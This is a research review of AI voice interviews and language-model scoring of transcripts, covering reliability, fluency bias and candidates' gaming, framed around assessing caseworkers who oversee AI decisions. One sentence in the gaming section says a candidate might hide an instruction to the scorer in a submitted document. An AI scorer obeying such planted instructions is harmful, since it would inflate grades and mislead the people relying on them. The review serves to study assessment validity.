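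*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes a graded oral final exam conducted by voice agents in a course on AI products at New York University's business school, with 36 students in one term and 37 in the next. Students had been handing in polished work that they couldn't explain in class. One agent confirmed the student's identity, another asked about decisions in the student's own project, and a third discussed a case from the course.

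Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 each scored the transcript from 0 to 4 on five dimensions, read the other two models' scores and reasons, and revised their own scores. Claude then produced the final grade. Agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.86 in the first term and from 0.65 to 0.90 in the second, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Only the lower figures, from before the models saw each other's scores, measure agreement between independent markers. Models that have read each other's scores may converge on a shared mistake. Ipeirotis and Rizakos say they can't rule this out, although the models cited evidence from the transcripts when they changed their scores.

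Ipeirotis and Rizakos state that agreement among the models doesn't make the grades correct. The instructor and a teaching assistant also graded all 36 exams from the first term. The instructor's grades were closest to the most lenient model's, but he accepted most of the stricter scores after reading the evidence behind them. The comparison was informal, and a marker who has seen a persuasive case for a lower grade is no longer independent.

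The agents also had trouble conducting the exam. In the first term, 31% of their questioning turns contained two or more separate questions, which students found confusing. The agents reworded questions when asked to repeat them, mistook silence for a dropped call, and interrupted students who were thinking. They also failed to follow an instruction to pick one of eight cases at random. They chose the same case in six of the first seven exams and, after the researchers removed it, chose another in 14 of the next 22. Anyone who had heard about earlier exams could have prepared for the likely case. For the second term, ordinary code drew the cases, and no case came up in more than 22% of exams. Other code caught turns with several questions and reduced their share to 11%.

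An exam like this can expose someone whose written work is better than their understanding, but it wouldn't catch a caseworker who explains her checking well but rarely does it.

### Two hiring experiments at micro1

Employers have at least compared AI interviews with later outcomes. Aka and colleagues ran two randomised experiments on micro1's platform. Two of the four authors, Ali Ansari and Nima Yazdani, list an affiliation with micro1.

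In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly divided them between recruiters who saw a CV and an automated CV score, and recruiters who also saw the AI interview report. Both groups drew up shortlists. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without seeing any reports or knowing which group had chosen them. Counting people who didn't turn up as failures, 46% of candidates shortlisted with the reports passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without them. The difference is 17.5 percentage points with a standard error of 8.5, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 points.

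Everyone in this comparison had completed the AI interview, so the interview can't have produced the result by driving away less motivated people. The recruiters with reports chose candidates with slightly worse CV scores but better AI skill ratings, so they evidently learned something from the reports that wasn't in the CVs.

The second experiment tested the whole process on 34,493 applicants for a junior web development job. Aka and colleagues randomly invited about three quarters of them to the AI interview, and a quarter of those invited completed it. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group. In the blind final interview, 54% of those shortlisted from the AI group passed, against 34% from the other group. This 20-point gap has a standard error of 11.8 points, so it is compatible with no effect. The gap grew to 26 points (standard error 11.7) after adjusting for candidates' characteristics.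 Even if the gain is real, it combines the effect of better information about candidates with the effect of selecting people willing to spend 40 minutes on an application. The AI group was also nearly three times as large, which could have made its top 35 stronger. The researchers estimate that this accounts for at most 4.5 points.

The AI rated about 21% of those who completed the interview "Not Familiar" with a required technology (React, JavaScript or CSS) that they had listed on their CV. Aka and colleagues asked an independent senior developer to read 60 of the transcripts and decide whether each candidate had shown any skill in each technology. The developer agreed with the AI on 96.1% of 180 judgments and was stricter in all seven disagreements. This is good evidence that the AI could tell from a transcript whether a candidate had shown any skill. It doesn't show that the AI could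 distinguish "Mid-level" from "Senior" candidates. Because the developer read the same answers as the AI, the comparison also doesn't show what the candidates would have done at work.

An overseer could inflate their CV in the same way. A caseworker might list experience checking AI decisions but be unable to name one way the system goes wrong. Questions with right and wrong answers seem well suited to exposing such gaps.

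Aka and colleagues also used the platform's past records to test how well a statistical model could predict who passed the final interview. They report the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen person who passed above a randomly chosen person who failed (0.5 is chance). Adding the AI ratings to the model raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior candidates and from 0.78 to 0.86 for everyone else. These figures might not hold for applicants in general, because all the candidates had already got past a recruiter and a few hiring managers may have heard what was in the reports. The ratings helped most for candidates with short track records, and many overseers of AI systems will have short track records in oversight.

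### A trial with 67,056 applications

The largest trial covered entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The voice agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters.

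| Outcome, as a share of all applications in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The relative increases are 12%, 18% and 17%, but each amounts to about one extra person per hundred applications. Most of the company's recruiters had expected the AI interviews to match theirs or do worse. The revised version, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), adds that the productivity of the people hired did not fall.

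Human recruiters judged all these interviews and made every hiring decision, while the AI only asked the questions. The trial therefore supports using AI to conduct interviews but provides no evidence about using it to score them, so it would not justify an office letting a model rate caseworkers "ready".

The AI interviews seem to have helped by being more thorough. Half of them covered at least ten of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the human-led interviews. The AI interviews also had more back-and-forth between interviewer and applicant, which was correlated with job offers in the human-led interviews.

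The recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted, and they gave those applicants higher scores than the ones they had interviewed themselves. Some of the extra offers might therefore reflect leniency. But lenient recruiters would presumably have hired weaker people, and retention points the other way. Among applicants who accepted an offer, 60% of those interviewed by the AI were still employed after a month, against 57% of the others. (After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company, which had supplied the data but had no part in the analysis.)

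These results may not carry over to oversight. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, warns that a fluent interview can still reward a communication style unrelated to job performance. Communication is most of the job in a call centre, so a phone interview in English is close to a sample of the work and should predict something about how people get on there. The caseworker's oversight consists largely of reading files alone, and a conversation isn't a sample of that. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian thinks current voice AI is best suited to high-volume, structured roles.

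### What counted as success

All of these results depend on the criterion the researchers chose. In the micro1 experiments, it was another interview. The hiring manager didn't know the AI's ratings, so they couldn't sway the decision, but a candidate who talks well about programming could still impress both the AI and the manager for that reason. Similarly, a caseworker who describes her checking persuasively could pass both interviews whether or not she checks carefully.

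Job offers are even weaker evidence, because the recruiters based them partly on the interview under study. Retention is better in that respect, since it records what people did afterwards. But a caseworker who approves every recommendation could stay in her job for years, and might well enjoy it more than a colleague who keeps reopening files does. A productivity measure could even favor her, because if her office counted cases closed per day, she would score higher by not checking the recommendations.

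Particular decisions may be hard to predict from any kind of interview. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), one language model interviewed people and another tried to predict their answers to 25 dilemmas from the transcripts. The paper concludes that interviews elicit traits rather than decision policies. A transcript might likewise show that the caseworker is conscientious without showing which refusals she would stop.

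None of the hiring trials or exams measured whether people noticed seeded errors in an AI system's output.

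## How language models score answers and whether fluency raises the score

After the caseworker's interview, a model has to turn the transcript into a score. On micro1's platform and in the oral exams, a model read the transcript and chose the grades itself. Some test makers instead ask the model narrow questions about each answer and use a formula to calculate the score from its responses. The method affects how much higher a polished answer scores than a clumsy one that makes the same points.

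### Direct grades and extracted features

In direct grading, the developer gives the model the question, the answer and a scale, and the model returns a grade. The instructions can be a single sentence or a long marking guide. In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring*, Huynh, Guerin and Callwood (2026) graded short interviews that test qualities such as empathy and ethical judgment. They suggest that well-structured prompts can replace training a special model on large numbers of marked answers. For personality tests, however, *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that scores from specially trained models matched people's descriptions of themselves most closely, and scores from models without special training matched them least. Agreement with self-descriptions is a doubtful standard for assessing readiness to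 oversee AI.

With either kind of model, direct grading leaves the weighing of the answer to the model. The model may give the caseworker four out of five and write a paragraph of reasons, but the office can't see how much each reason affected the score.

The other design splits the job in two. A model first records whether the answer has certain features, and a regression then weighs them. (A regression is a statistical procedure that here picks the weights that bring the formula's results closest to the scores human raters gave to past answers.) For a question about a suspicious refusal, the formula might be:

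score = 1 + 1.5a + 1.0b + 0.5c

Here a is 1 if the answer names a check that could expose the error and 0 if it doesn't. Likewise, b is 1 if the answer explains what result would show that the system was wrong, and c is 1 if it identifies who can stop the decision. A caseworker who says she would compare the income figure with the payslips and names who can stop the decision, but doesn't explain what the payslips would show, gets 1 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 3. These weights are invented, but with a real formula she could also see how many points she lost by leaving out that explanation.

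The formula has no term for vocabulary, but fluency can still raise the score if the model more readily finds a feature in a well-phrased answer. Fluency can also raise the score through the weights if the human raters liked polished answers, since the regression will then give extra weight to whatever features those answers tend to have.

The design also depends on the model finding the features correctly. *Using LLMs to identify features of personal and professional skills* (Walsh, Ivan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 162 typed answers to Casper, an admissions test that asks applicants how they would handle situations such as a manager taking credit for their work. Two researchers had classified each answer on seven features, including how well it justified the proposed action and whether it considered everyone's point of view. Five models then did the same, with a separate prompt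 for each feature.

The researchers' agreement with each other ranged from 0.36 to 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The best model matched them on only one feature, whether the applicant said they needed more information (0.66, against 0.64 between the researchers). On the other six, the best model fell short by 0.18 to 0.40. Much of the disagreement came from applying different thresholds. The researchers marked 5–6% of answers as ignoring somebody's legitimate concerns, while OpenAI's o4-mini marked 22%. Describing each level in more detail raised that model's agreement on this feature from 0.17 to 0.38.

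The models easily found the feature that particular phrases signal, such as "gather more information". In a benefits office, a model could probably tell whether a caseworker says she would ask for the file. It would have more trouble judging whether she gives a good reason to expect the error to show up there, and that reason is better evidence that she could find it. The study dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

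### Nine models and ten answers

An office might reasonably start by checking whether a model gives the same answer the same grade twice. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026), an audit posted in July, did this for direct grading. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rated ten answers to common interview questions, such as how the candidate had dealt with failure or tough feedback. The models were prompted to act as an interviewer for a software engineering job and pick one of five grades, from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire", with no explanation of what the grades meant. They rated each answer 10 to 50 times in each setting, for 4,600 ratings in total.

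The models gave "Leaning Hire" 77% of the time, "Leaning No Hire" 14%, "Hire" 8% and "Strong Hire" less than half a percent. No model chose "No Hire". The entropy of this distribution is about the same as if the models had used two grades equally often, and the audit concludes that the five-point scale has collapsed into a two-point one.

But all ten answers came from a popular online collection of model answers. If they were about equally good, even a perfect rater would have given them similar grades and had no reason to say "No Hire". The audit therefore can't show whether the grades were similar because the rater used too little of the scale or because the answers were alike.

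Better evidence comes from *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), in which 18 models scored student essays that human raters had spread across the whole scale. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that humans had given a 6, and 2.15 to those that humans had given a 1. The typical model gave a matching extreme score to only 3% of the essays that humans had marked 5 or 6. So models do seem to crowd their grades toward the middle. If the benefits office reserved "ready" for the top grade, it might find hardly anyone ready, possibly because the model rarely gives top grades.

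The audit measured consistency with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between answers. The ICC ranged from 0.16 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.85 for GPT-5.4-pro. According to the text, only one model passed 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, but the results table lists three above it.

A model can have a low ICC even if it usually gives the same answer the same grade. GPT-5.4-mini scored only 0.34, yet even in its worst run it repeated its grade every time for 60% of the answers. It gave nearly all the answers "Leaning Hire", so grades varied very little between answers, and a few stray grades were enough to outweigh that variation. The same model might get a much higher ICC if it graded ten caseworkers of very different ability.

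The models also disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.52 on Krippendorff's alpha, below the 0.667 that researchers usually want before drawing even tentative conclusions. GPT-5.4-pro rated the answers about conflict and tough feedback "Leaning No Hire" every time, while GPT-5.4-mini rated them "Leaning Hire" every time. An office that switched from one model to the other would have changed the result for every candidate with those answers.

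Two of the audit's more striking claims are weaker than they sound. The first is that models from the same company agree less than models from rival companies. This is true of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-pro, whose rankings of the answers correlated at only 0.25 to 0.31, but two Gemini models correlated at 0.94 and two Claude models at 0.89, both higher than any pair from different companies. The second is that identical answers received grades two steps apart depending on the question. But each question had its own answer, so the answers may have differed in quality.

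No one collected human ratings of the ten answers either, so the audit shows that the choice of model can determine the grade, but it doesn't show which model was right.

### The cost of noise

Suppose an office wants to know how well interview scores predict the share of seeded errors that its caseworkers catch. If both measurements were perfect, the correlation would be 0.5, which is unusually high for an interview. Random measurement error lowers the expected correlation to 0.5 times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, the same factor that sets the reliability ceiling.

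If the scores have a reliability of 0.34, as with GPT-5.4-mini, and the count of errors caught has a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.5 × √(0.34 × 0.7), or about 0.24. The scores would then explain about 6% of the variation in how many errors people catch, compared with 25% if both measurements were perfect. A small pilot could easily fail to detect a correlation of 0.24, and the office might then drop an interview that asked good questions.

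The cheapest remedy is to have the model score each transcript several times and take the average. If the errors in different runs are independent, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of five:

(5 × 0.34) ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.34) = 0.72

The observed correlation then rises to 0.5 × √(0.72 × 0.7), or about 0.36. Each further run would raise it by less, and even a perfectly reliable scorer would bring it only to 0.42, because the count of errors caught is also noisy. At that point the office would gain more by planting more errors than by adding runs.

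This calculation treats all the noise in the scores as variation between runs. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeating a fixed prompt measures only that kind of noise. If an office uses a single wording of the scoring instructions, repeated runs won't remove that wording's effect on the scores. For example, if "Would she notice a wrongful refusal?" and "Rate her ability to detect wrongful refusals" produce different rankings of the same caseworkers, averaging five runs of the first question will only make the first ranking more stable.

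### Generalisability theory

Psychologists use generalisability theory to estimate how much each source of error affects a score. The theory treats a score as one draw from all the scores the person could have received under conditions the tester would find equally acceptable. For an AI scorer, those conditions include other wordings of the instructions, other models and other runs. The tester has every model score every answer several times with every wording, then splits the variation in the scores by source.

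In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) explains the method with simulated data on 120 short requests by English learners asking a professor for more time. Three models scored each request from 0 to 5, with four prompt wordings and five runs per wording, for a total of 7,200 scores. Researchers would normally stop after checking whether repeated runs agree, and in this case the runs agreed very well, with a median alpha of 0.93.

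The full analysis gave a less favorable result, with differences between the answers making up 67.5% of the variation in scores. The largest source of error, at 9.5%, was that the models ranked the answers differently. Variation between runs made up 6.7%, and the rest came from the wordings, from some models being stricter than others, and from combinations of these.

The generalisability coefficient, G, is the share of variance that reflects real differences between answers once the tester leaves out errors that shift everyone's score equally. For one wording, one model and one run, using Kishore's variances:

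G = 1.089 ÷ (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108) = 0.74

The first number is the variance between answers. The other four are error variances. They arise, in order, because different wordings rank the answers differently, because different models do, because particular combinations of wording and model do, and because scores vary between repeated runs. Averaging reduces an error only if the tester varies its source. Averaging five runs divides the run variance of 0.108 by five but leaves the other three errors unchanged, so G rises only to 0.78. Averaging across two models divides the 0.154 by two.

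G is the right figure for ranking people. To compare them with a pass mark, the office also has to account for how strict or lenient each model is, because a strict model can put a whole group below the mark without changing anyone's rank. A second coefficient, called dependability, also counts these differences in strictness as error.

| Wordings × models × runs | Model calls per answer | G (ranking) | Dependability (pass mark) |
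|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

With these numbers, one call to each of three models beats five calls to a single model. The last column is the relevant one for an office that rates people "ready" or "not ready", and the usual design of one model and one prompt does worst there.

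Kishore chose the sizes of these errors for teaching, and real ones will differ. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) applied the same theory to actual model ratings and found that the choice among three kinds of prompt mattered little compared with other sources of variation. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adds that more runs and more wordings won't remove the effect of choosing a particular model or scoring method. The office has to try several models and scoring methods, or report how much the scores change across them.

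In the simulation's last step, which is more relevant to fluency, Kishore averaged the scores over all four wordings and three models and compared them with those of three simulated human raters. The correlation was 0.88, the averages were almost identical, and the scores met the usual benchmarks for agreement. But for every 9.5 extra words (one standard deviation) in an answer, the models' scores rose by 0.23 points more than the simulated raters' did. An answer 19 words longer than average would therefore gain almost half a point more from the models than from the raters.

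Kishore built this bias into the data, so the result is no evidence that real models have it. It does prove that a scorer can pass every check of reliability and agreement and still be biased in this way. A bias that every model shares even raises G, because it looks like a real difference between answers. The test that exposed the bias subtracts the human score from the model's score for each answer and checks whether the gap grows with length. An office could run the same test using the number of governance terms instead of length.

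### Grades, scores and comparisons

Results also depend on the format the model must reply in. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested six formats on CVs. For each of 14 jobs, they used a model to write a CV with exactly the required qualifications, then made versions with one to three of these removed or one to three preferred qualifications added, giving 210 CVs in total. Four models with publicly available weights judged each CV 20 times.

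A judge should think less of a candidate who has lost three required qualifications. The table gives the number of jobs, out of 14, for which each model's average judgment fell.

| Model | Shortlist or reject | Grade from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 13 | 14 |

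MiniMax-M3's average score for a backend software engineer candidate fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed, but the model shortlisted the candidate every time, with or without them. An office that asked a model only for "ready" or "not ready" could therefore miss a large difference between two caseworkers.

The comparison makes the 0–100 scale look slightly better than it is. An average of 20 such scores almost always changes at least slightly, so a model that scored at random would appear to respond correctly about half the time. When the researchers added three preferred qualifications, Nemotron-3-Ultra's scores rose for nine of the 14 jobs, not many more than the seven expected by chance. However, random scoring would very rarely produce correct responses for 13 or 14 of the jobs.

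With finer scores, the office has to choose a pass mark, and it can't copy one from elsewhere because the best mark differs between models. Roy and colleagues looked for the score that best separated the CVs each model would shortlist from those it would reject. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for two of the others. With those pass marks, a caseworker who scored 60 would pass with MiniMax-M3 but fail with the other two.

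The researchers also asked the models to mark particular qualifications as present, absent or unclear, which is close to feature extraction. All four reliably detected added qualifications, but when the researchers removed required ones, the models' detection rates ranged from 26% to 87%. This is a serious problem for the formula design, because if the model marks a check as present when the caseworker never mentioned it, the formula will still add the points.

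Asking a model which of two candidates is better avoids the pass mark, but the order of the candidates affects the answer. All four models picked the stronger CV more often when it came second. Two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first, so for those two the order mattered more than the qualifications. With four CVs at once, the strongest did best when it came last. Offices that compare candidates this way should at least run each comparison in both orders.

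Interview transcripts are longer and messier than these CVs, and even the CVs did not always have a clear right answer. Human experts agreed with the intended ranking in about 80% of 186 judgments.

### Scores on a question that tests nothing

A fluent person tends to sound good whatever the question is. One way to measure this is to ask a question unrelated to the job and see whether its score predicts the scores on the job-related questions. *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments* tested this with 117 people, who wrote answers to 12 questions about collaboration, communication, leadership and critical thinking, and to one neutral question. A language model scored each answer on an 11-point scale.

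The competency scores correlated substantially with each other and with scores on the neutral question, so some common factor was raising people's scores on all the questions. It could be fluency, effort, answer length or a mixture of these, and the study attributes it to the method of testing.

The researchers then removed whatever each competency score shared with the neutral score. To see how this works, suppose that scores for leadership and critical thinking correlate at 0.60, and that each also correlates at 0.60 with the neutral question. The correlation that remains between them is

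(0.60 − 0.60 × 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60²) = 0.24 ÷ 0.64 = 0.375

In this example, over a third of the original correlation was due to whatever the neutral question measured.

In the actual study, three separate factors remained after this step. Communication and leadership formed one factor, which correlated with open-mindedness. Collaboration correlated with conscientiousness, and critical thinking with verbal reasoning. The scores therefore contained more than a general impression of the writer. But the model was supposed to measure four skills and separated only three, and 117 people is a small sample for this kind of analysis. The link between critical thinking and verbal reasoning is also ambiguous. Good reasoners may think more critically, or the model may have given higher critical thinking scores to people who are good with words.

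A benefits office could easily copy the idea. Before asking the caseworker about wrongful refusals, the interviewer could ask her to describe how she would plan a day trip. If her oversight score is no higher than her day-trip score would predict, it is little evidence of skill at oversight. But people who are good at the job may also be good at explaining things in general. In that case, removing everything the two scores share would remove some of the competence along with the fluency.

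### Changing the wording but not the content

A more direct test is to rewrite an answer without changing what it says and then score it again. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did this and had two models, LLaMA and Qwen, grade the answers directly. Writing style strongly affected essay grades but had much less effect in mathematics and programming, where a model can recognise a correct solution in casual language. The mathematics result is only limited reassurance, because the models gave nearly every answer close to full marks, which left little room for style to change the grade. In essays, style is often part of what the grader is supposed to judge.

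Still, the pattern suggests that fluency influences scores more when the marking guide is vague. Someone can answer "How would you ensure responsible use of the system?" with a general essay, but a question about what would reveal a particular wrongful refusal has some right answers, and a grader who knows them has less need to judge the reply by how it sounds.

The best evidence that a scorer can ignore style comes from *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026), which tested the formula design. The system scores students' answers about how they would handle difficult situations at college or work. Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series extract features chosen for each question, such as suggesting ways to manage a disagreement, and a regression turns these into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan built the system from 26,571 answers scored by human raters, then altered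 545 of them in various ways and compared the new scores with the old ones.

Padding an answer didn't raise its score. Adding a sentence that named the skill being tested left scores almost unchanged, as did restating the situation, which lengthened the average answer by 77%. Pasting in a second copy of the whole answer lowered scores by 0.24 standard deviations. Spelling errors made little difference until the researchers had garbled about a third of the characters, enough to make the text hard for a human to read.

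Adding a stock sentence that promised to approach the situation respectfully and without judgment did raise the average score, from 3.11 to 3.28, an effect of 0.16 standard deviations. The spread of scores also shrank, which is consistent with the sentence helping weak answers more than strong ones. Oversight interviews have their own stock sentences, such as a promise to escalate any concerns and keep a human in the loop. The researchers tried only one sentence, and several together could have a larger effect, especially if candidates learn which ones work.

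Walsh and Ivan also had a model rewrite the answers in simpler or more complex language. They measured the complexity of the rewritten answers with a reading grade level, which uses word and sentence length to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs.

| Average reading grade level | Average words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 42.3 | 2.89 |
| 4.7 | 47.1 | 3.00 |
| 6.5 | 48.9 | 3.05 |
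| 7.6 | 48.2 | 3.10 |
| 8.6 | 47.7 | 3.08 |
| 10.5 (original answers) | 54.0 | 3.11 |
| 13.2 | 48.9 | 3.22 |

They conclude that vocabulary and sentence structure hardly matter, and emphasise that versions up to about six grade levels apart differed by only around 0.1 standard deviations. That comparison is accurate, but the scores rise at almost every step. The simplest and most complex versions differ by a third of a point on a scale that spans four points, which is more than a quarter of the standard deviation in the original scores.

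Some of this gap may be legitimate, because the simplest versions were about a fifth shorter than the originals and may have lost some content. Lost content can't explain why the most complex versions scored higher than the originals, since they were also shorter. A third of a point is small compared with the difference between a good and a bad answer, but it would matter to a caseworker near the pass mark who speaks in short, plain sentences, perhaps because she is working in her second language.

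The researchers also paired answers with the wrong questions. The average score fell from 3.11 to 1.69 when the new question tested a different skill, but only to 2.38 when it tested the same skill. So a student could miss the point of a question and still get some credit for showing the right general behaviour. Similarly, a caseworker with one good answer about escalation might get some of the marks by using it for any question on the subject.

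Both authors work for Acuity Insights, which administers the test, and they studied only their own system. They also didn't have a model grade the altered answers directly, so the result could be due to the formula, the newer models or well-chosen features. The answers averaged 54 typed words, and a half-hour conversation gives a speaker many more chances to impress.

### Automated video interviews

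Researchers have also used slightly older technology to score recorded video interviews and compared the scores with performance at work. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, 2024) validated scores for 15 competencies, including adaptability, problem solving and composure. Four of its five authors worked at HireVue, which sells such interviews.

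Their system also has two stages, but nobody chose the features for their relevance to the competency. Software transcribes the interview and records which words occur in it. A language model called RoBERTa adds 768 numbers that represent the meaning of the text. A regression then finds the combination of these features that best reproduces the scores of trained human raters. If confident phrasing correlates with high human scores, it can raise the system's scores too.

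The automated scores correlated at 0.66 with the human ratings. When people took a second interview for the same competency, on average about six weeks later, their two scores correlated at 0.72. This is stronger evidence of reliability than repeated runs on one transcript, because the applicants gave new answers. Among 1,124 people in five organisations, the scores correlated at 0.24 with measures of job performance such as customer satisfaction and supervisors' ratings. In earlier research, the correlation for structured interviews with human raters was 0.32. In one of the five samples, maintenance workers answered a question about safety, and their scores correlated at 0.20 with their supervisors' ratings of their effectiveness three months into the job.

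Even a well-tested commercial system that drew on thousands of rated interviews explained only about 6% of the differences in job performance. That figure gives a sense of scale, but no equivalent exists for oversight, and job performance isn't a close substitute for it.

The scores for different competencies were also not clearly distinct. They correlated with each other at 0.58 on average, not far below the 0.66 correlation between automated and human scores for the same competency. The automated score for communication correlated at 0.74 with the scores for other competencies, significantly more than with human ratings of communication.

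This is unsurprising given how Liff and colleagues built the system. Before using RoBERTa for any of the competencies, they trained it to predict human ratings of communication. The human raters had also scored communication from the same answers as every other competency. Liff and colleagues also offer a reasonable and more innocent explanation, that people who express themselves clearly give raters more evidence of their other abilities. Even so, an office buying the 15 scores should know that they may largely measure how well people talk.

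### Why agreement with human raters can't settle the question

Nearly all of this research uses human raters as the standard, and human raters respond to fluency too. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), human scores depended more on an essay's length than a model's did when the task was to give one overall grade. Similarly, the 18 models in *Close in Order, Off in Scale* agreed best with human raters on the essay topics where human scores depended least on length, although there were only seven topics. A model may therefore disagree with human raters because it correctly ignores something, such as length, that influenced their scores.

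A simple calculation shows how agreement with a human rater can mislead. Suppose the rater's scores consist of competence, fluency and chance in equal parts, all unrelated. One model's scores consist only of competence and chance, in equal parts. Another model's scores consist of competence, fluency and its own chance errors, in the same proportions as the human's.

| | Correlation with the human rater | Correlation with competence |
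|---|---|---|
| Model that ignores fluency | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Model that rewards fluency | 0.67 | 0.58 |

An office that chose by agreement with the human rater would pick the worse model by a wide margin. The office would also be wrong to assume that the human rater was better than either model, since the human scores in this example correlate with competence at only 0.58. The numbers are artificial, but the problem arises whenever raters and models share a preference unrelated to the job. Training raters better would reduce the problem, for instance by having them mark specific points in a written summary instead of the speaker's own words.

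The same problem affects the formula design, because the weights are usually based on human scores. The office could instead set the weights according to what an overseer has to do, or fit them to the number of seeded errors that people catch. That scorer might agree less with experienced interviewers but be more useful.

On the evidence so far, the scoring designs most likely to resist fluency check for specific content, use features defined in advance and give style no direct effect on the score. Walsh and Ivan's system has these properties and did well on most of its tests. A single overall grade for an open-ended answer seems riskier, as does a regression that can use any word that pleased a human rater. This ranking is provisional because the studies used different tests, models and kinds of answer, and none tried both kinds of design on the same set of altered answers.

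Offices can test their own scorer without waiting for that study. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on pairs of CVs in which one candidate has every qualification the other has and more, so the right choice is clear without a human rater. It rejects agreement with human recruiters as a standard because recruiters make mistakes and have biases. Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 96% of these pairs. In other pairs the candidates are equally qualified and a valid judge should have no preference, but models often chose one anyway.

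The same method would work with interview transcripts. An office could take a caseworker's halting answer about the payslips and write two equally smooth versions, one that makes the same points and one that leaves out the payslips. A scorer that measures content should give the original and the complete smooth version the same mark, and the version without the payslips a lower one. If the version without the payslips scores higher than the original, the scorer is giving more weight to fluency than to knowing where to look.

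## How candidates adapt to and game an AI assessor

Researchers altered the answers in the tests of scoring systems, but real candidates alter their own and can tell each other which changes work. This is a form of self-presentation, which is what people do, honestly or not, to make a good impression on an assessor. A caseworker who wants to be rated "ready" might adopt a more businesslike tone or rehearse phrases she expects to score well. She might also read out answers that another model wrote, or hide an instruction to the scorer in a document she hands in.

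### Self-presentation with human interviewers

People were doing most of this long before AI interviewers existed. *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (Peck and Levashina, 2017) cites a 2009 meta-analysis by Barrick and colleagues, in which efforts to manage impressions correlated at .47 with interview ratings but only .15 with job performance. Squaring these correlations suggests that such efforts account for about 22% of the variance in interview ratings and 2% of the variance in job performance.

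In Peck and Levashina's own analysis of 18 articles, the gap was much smaller. Self-promotion, such as talking up one's achievements, correlated at .24 with interview ratings and .18 with performance ratings. The 95% confidence intervals (.13 to .35 and −.04 to .39) overlap so much that the true values could easily be equal. Performance was also measured by ratings, usually from supervisors, and employees can win over supervisors too. Flattery and similar tactics correlated more strongly with performance ratings (.25) than with interview ratings (.17). A count of the errors a caseworker catches would be harder to influence this way.

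Impression management seems to work better for candidates with work experience. It correlated with interview ratings at .36 among people already in work and .15 among students, and most candidates for an oversight role would be in work. These correlations don't prove that candidates fooled anyone, since capable people may have more achievements to talk up.

The correlation also depended on who did the rating. It was .27 when the interviewer rated the candidate and .11, which is compatible with zero, when a separate observer did. Peck and Levashina suggest that interviewers struggle to separate self-presentation from substance when they ask, listen and rate all at once. A model that scores a finished transcript is in the observer's position, so self-promotion may affect its ratings less. But Peck and Levashina's explanation concerns limits on human attention, and a model could reward self-promotion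 for other reasons.

### Sounding more analytical

Candidates adjust to what they think the assessor will reward, and many people think an AI will reward logic. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, which found that people stress their analytical traits and play down intuition and emotion when they expect an AI to judge them.

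In one study, 1,789 people applied to join an exclusive pool of research participants by ranking four analytical and four intuitive attributes according to how well each described them. Applicants tended to rank the analytical attributes higher when they expected an algorithm to assess them than when they expected a person to. The ranks of the four analytical attributes had a median total of 16 with an algorithm and 18 with a person. Putting all four first gives a total of 10, and mixing the two kinds evenly gives 18.

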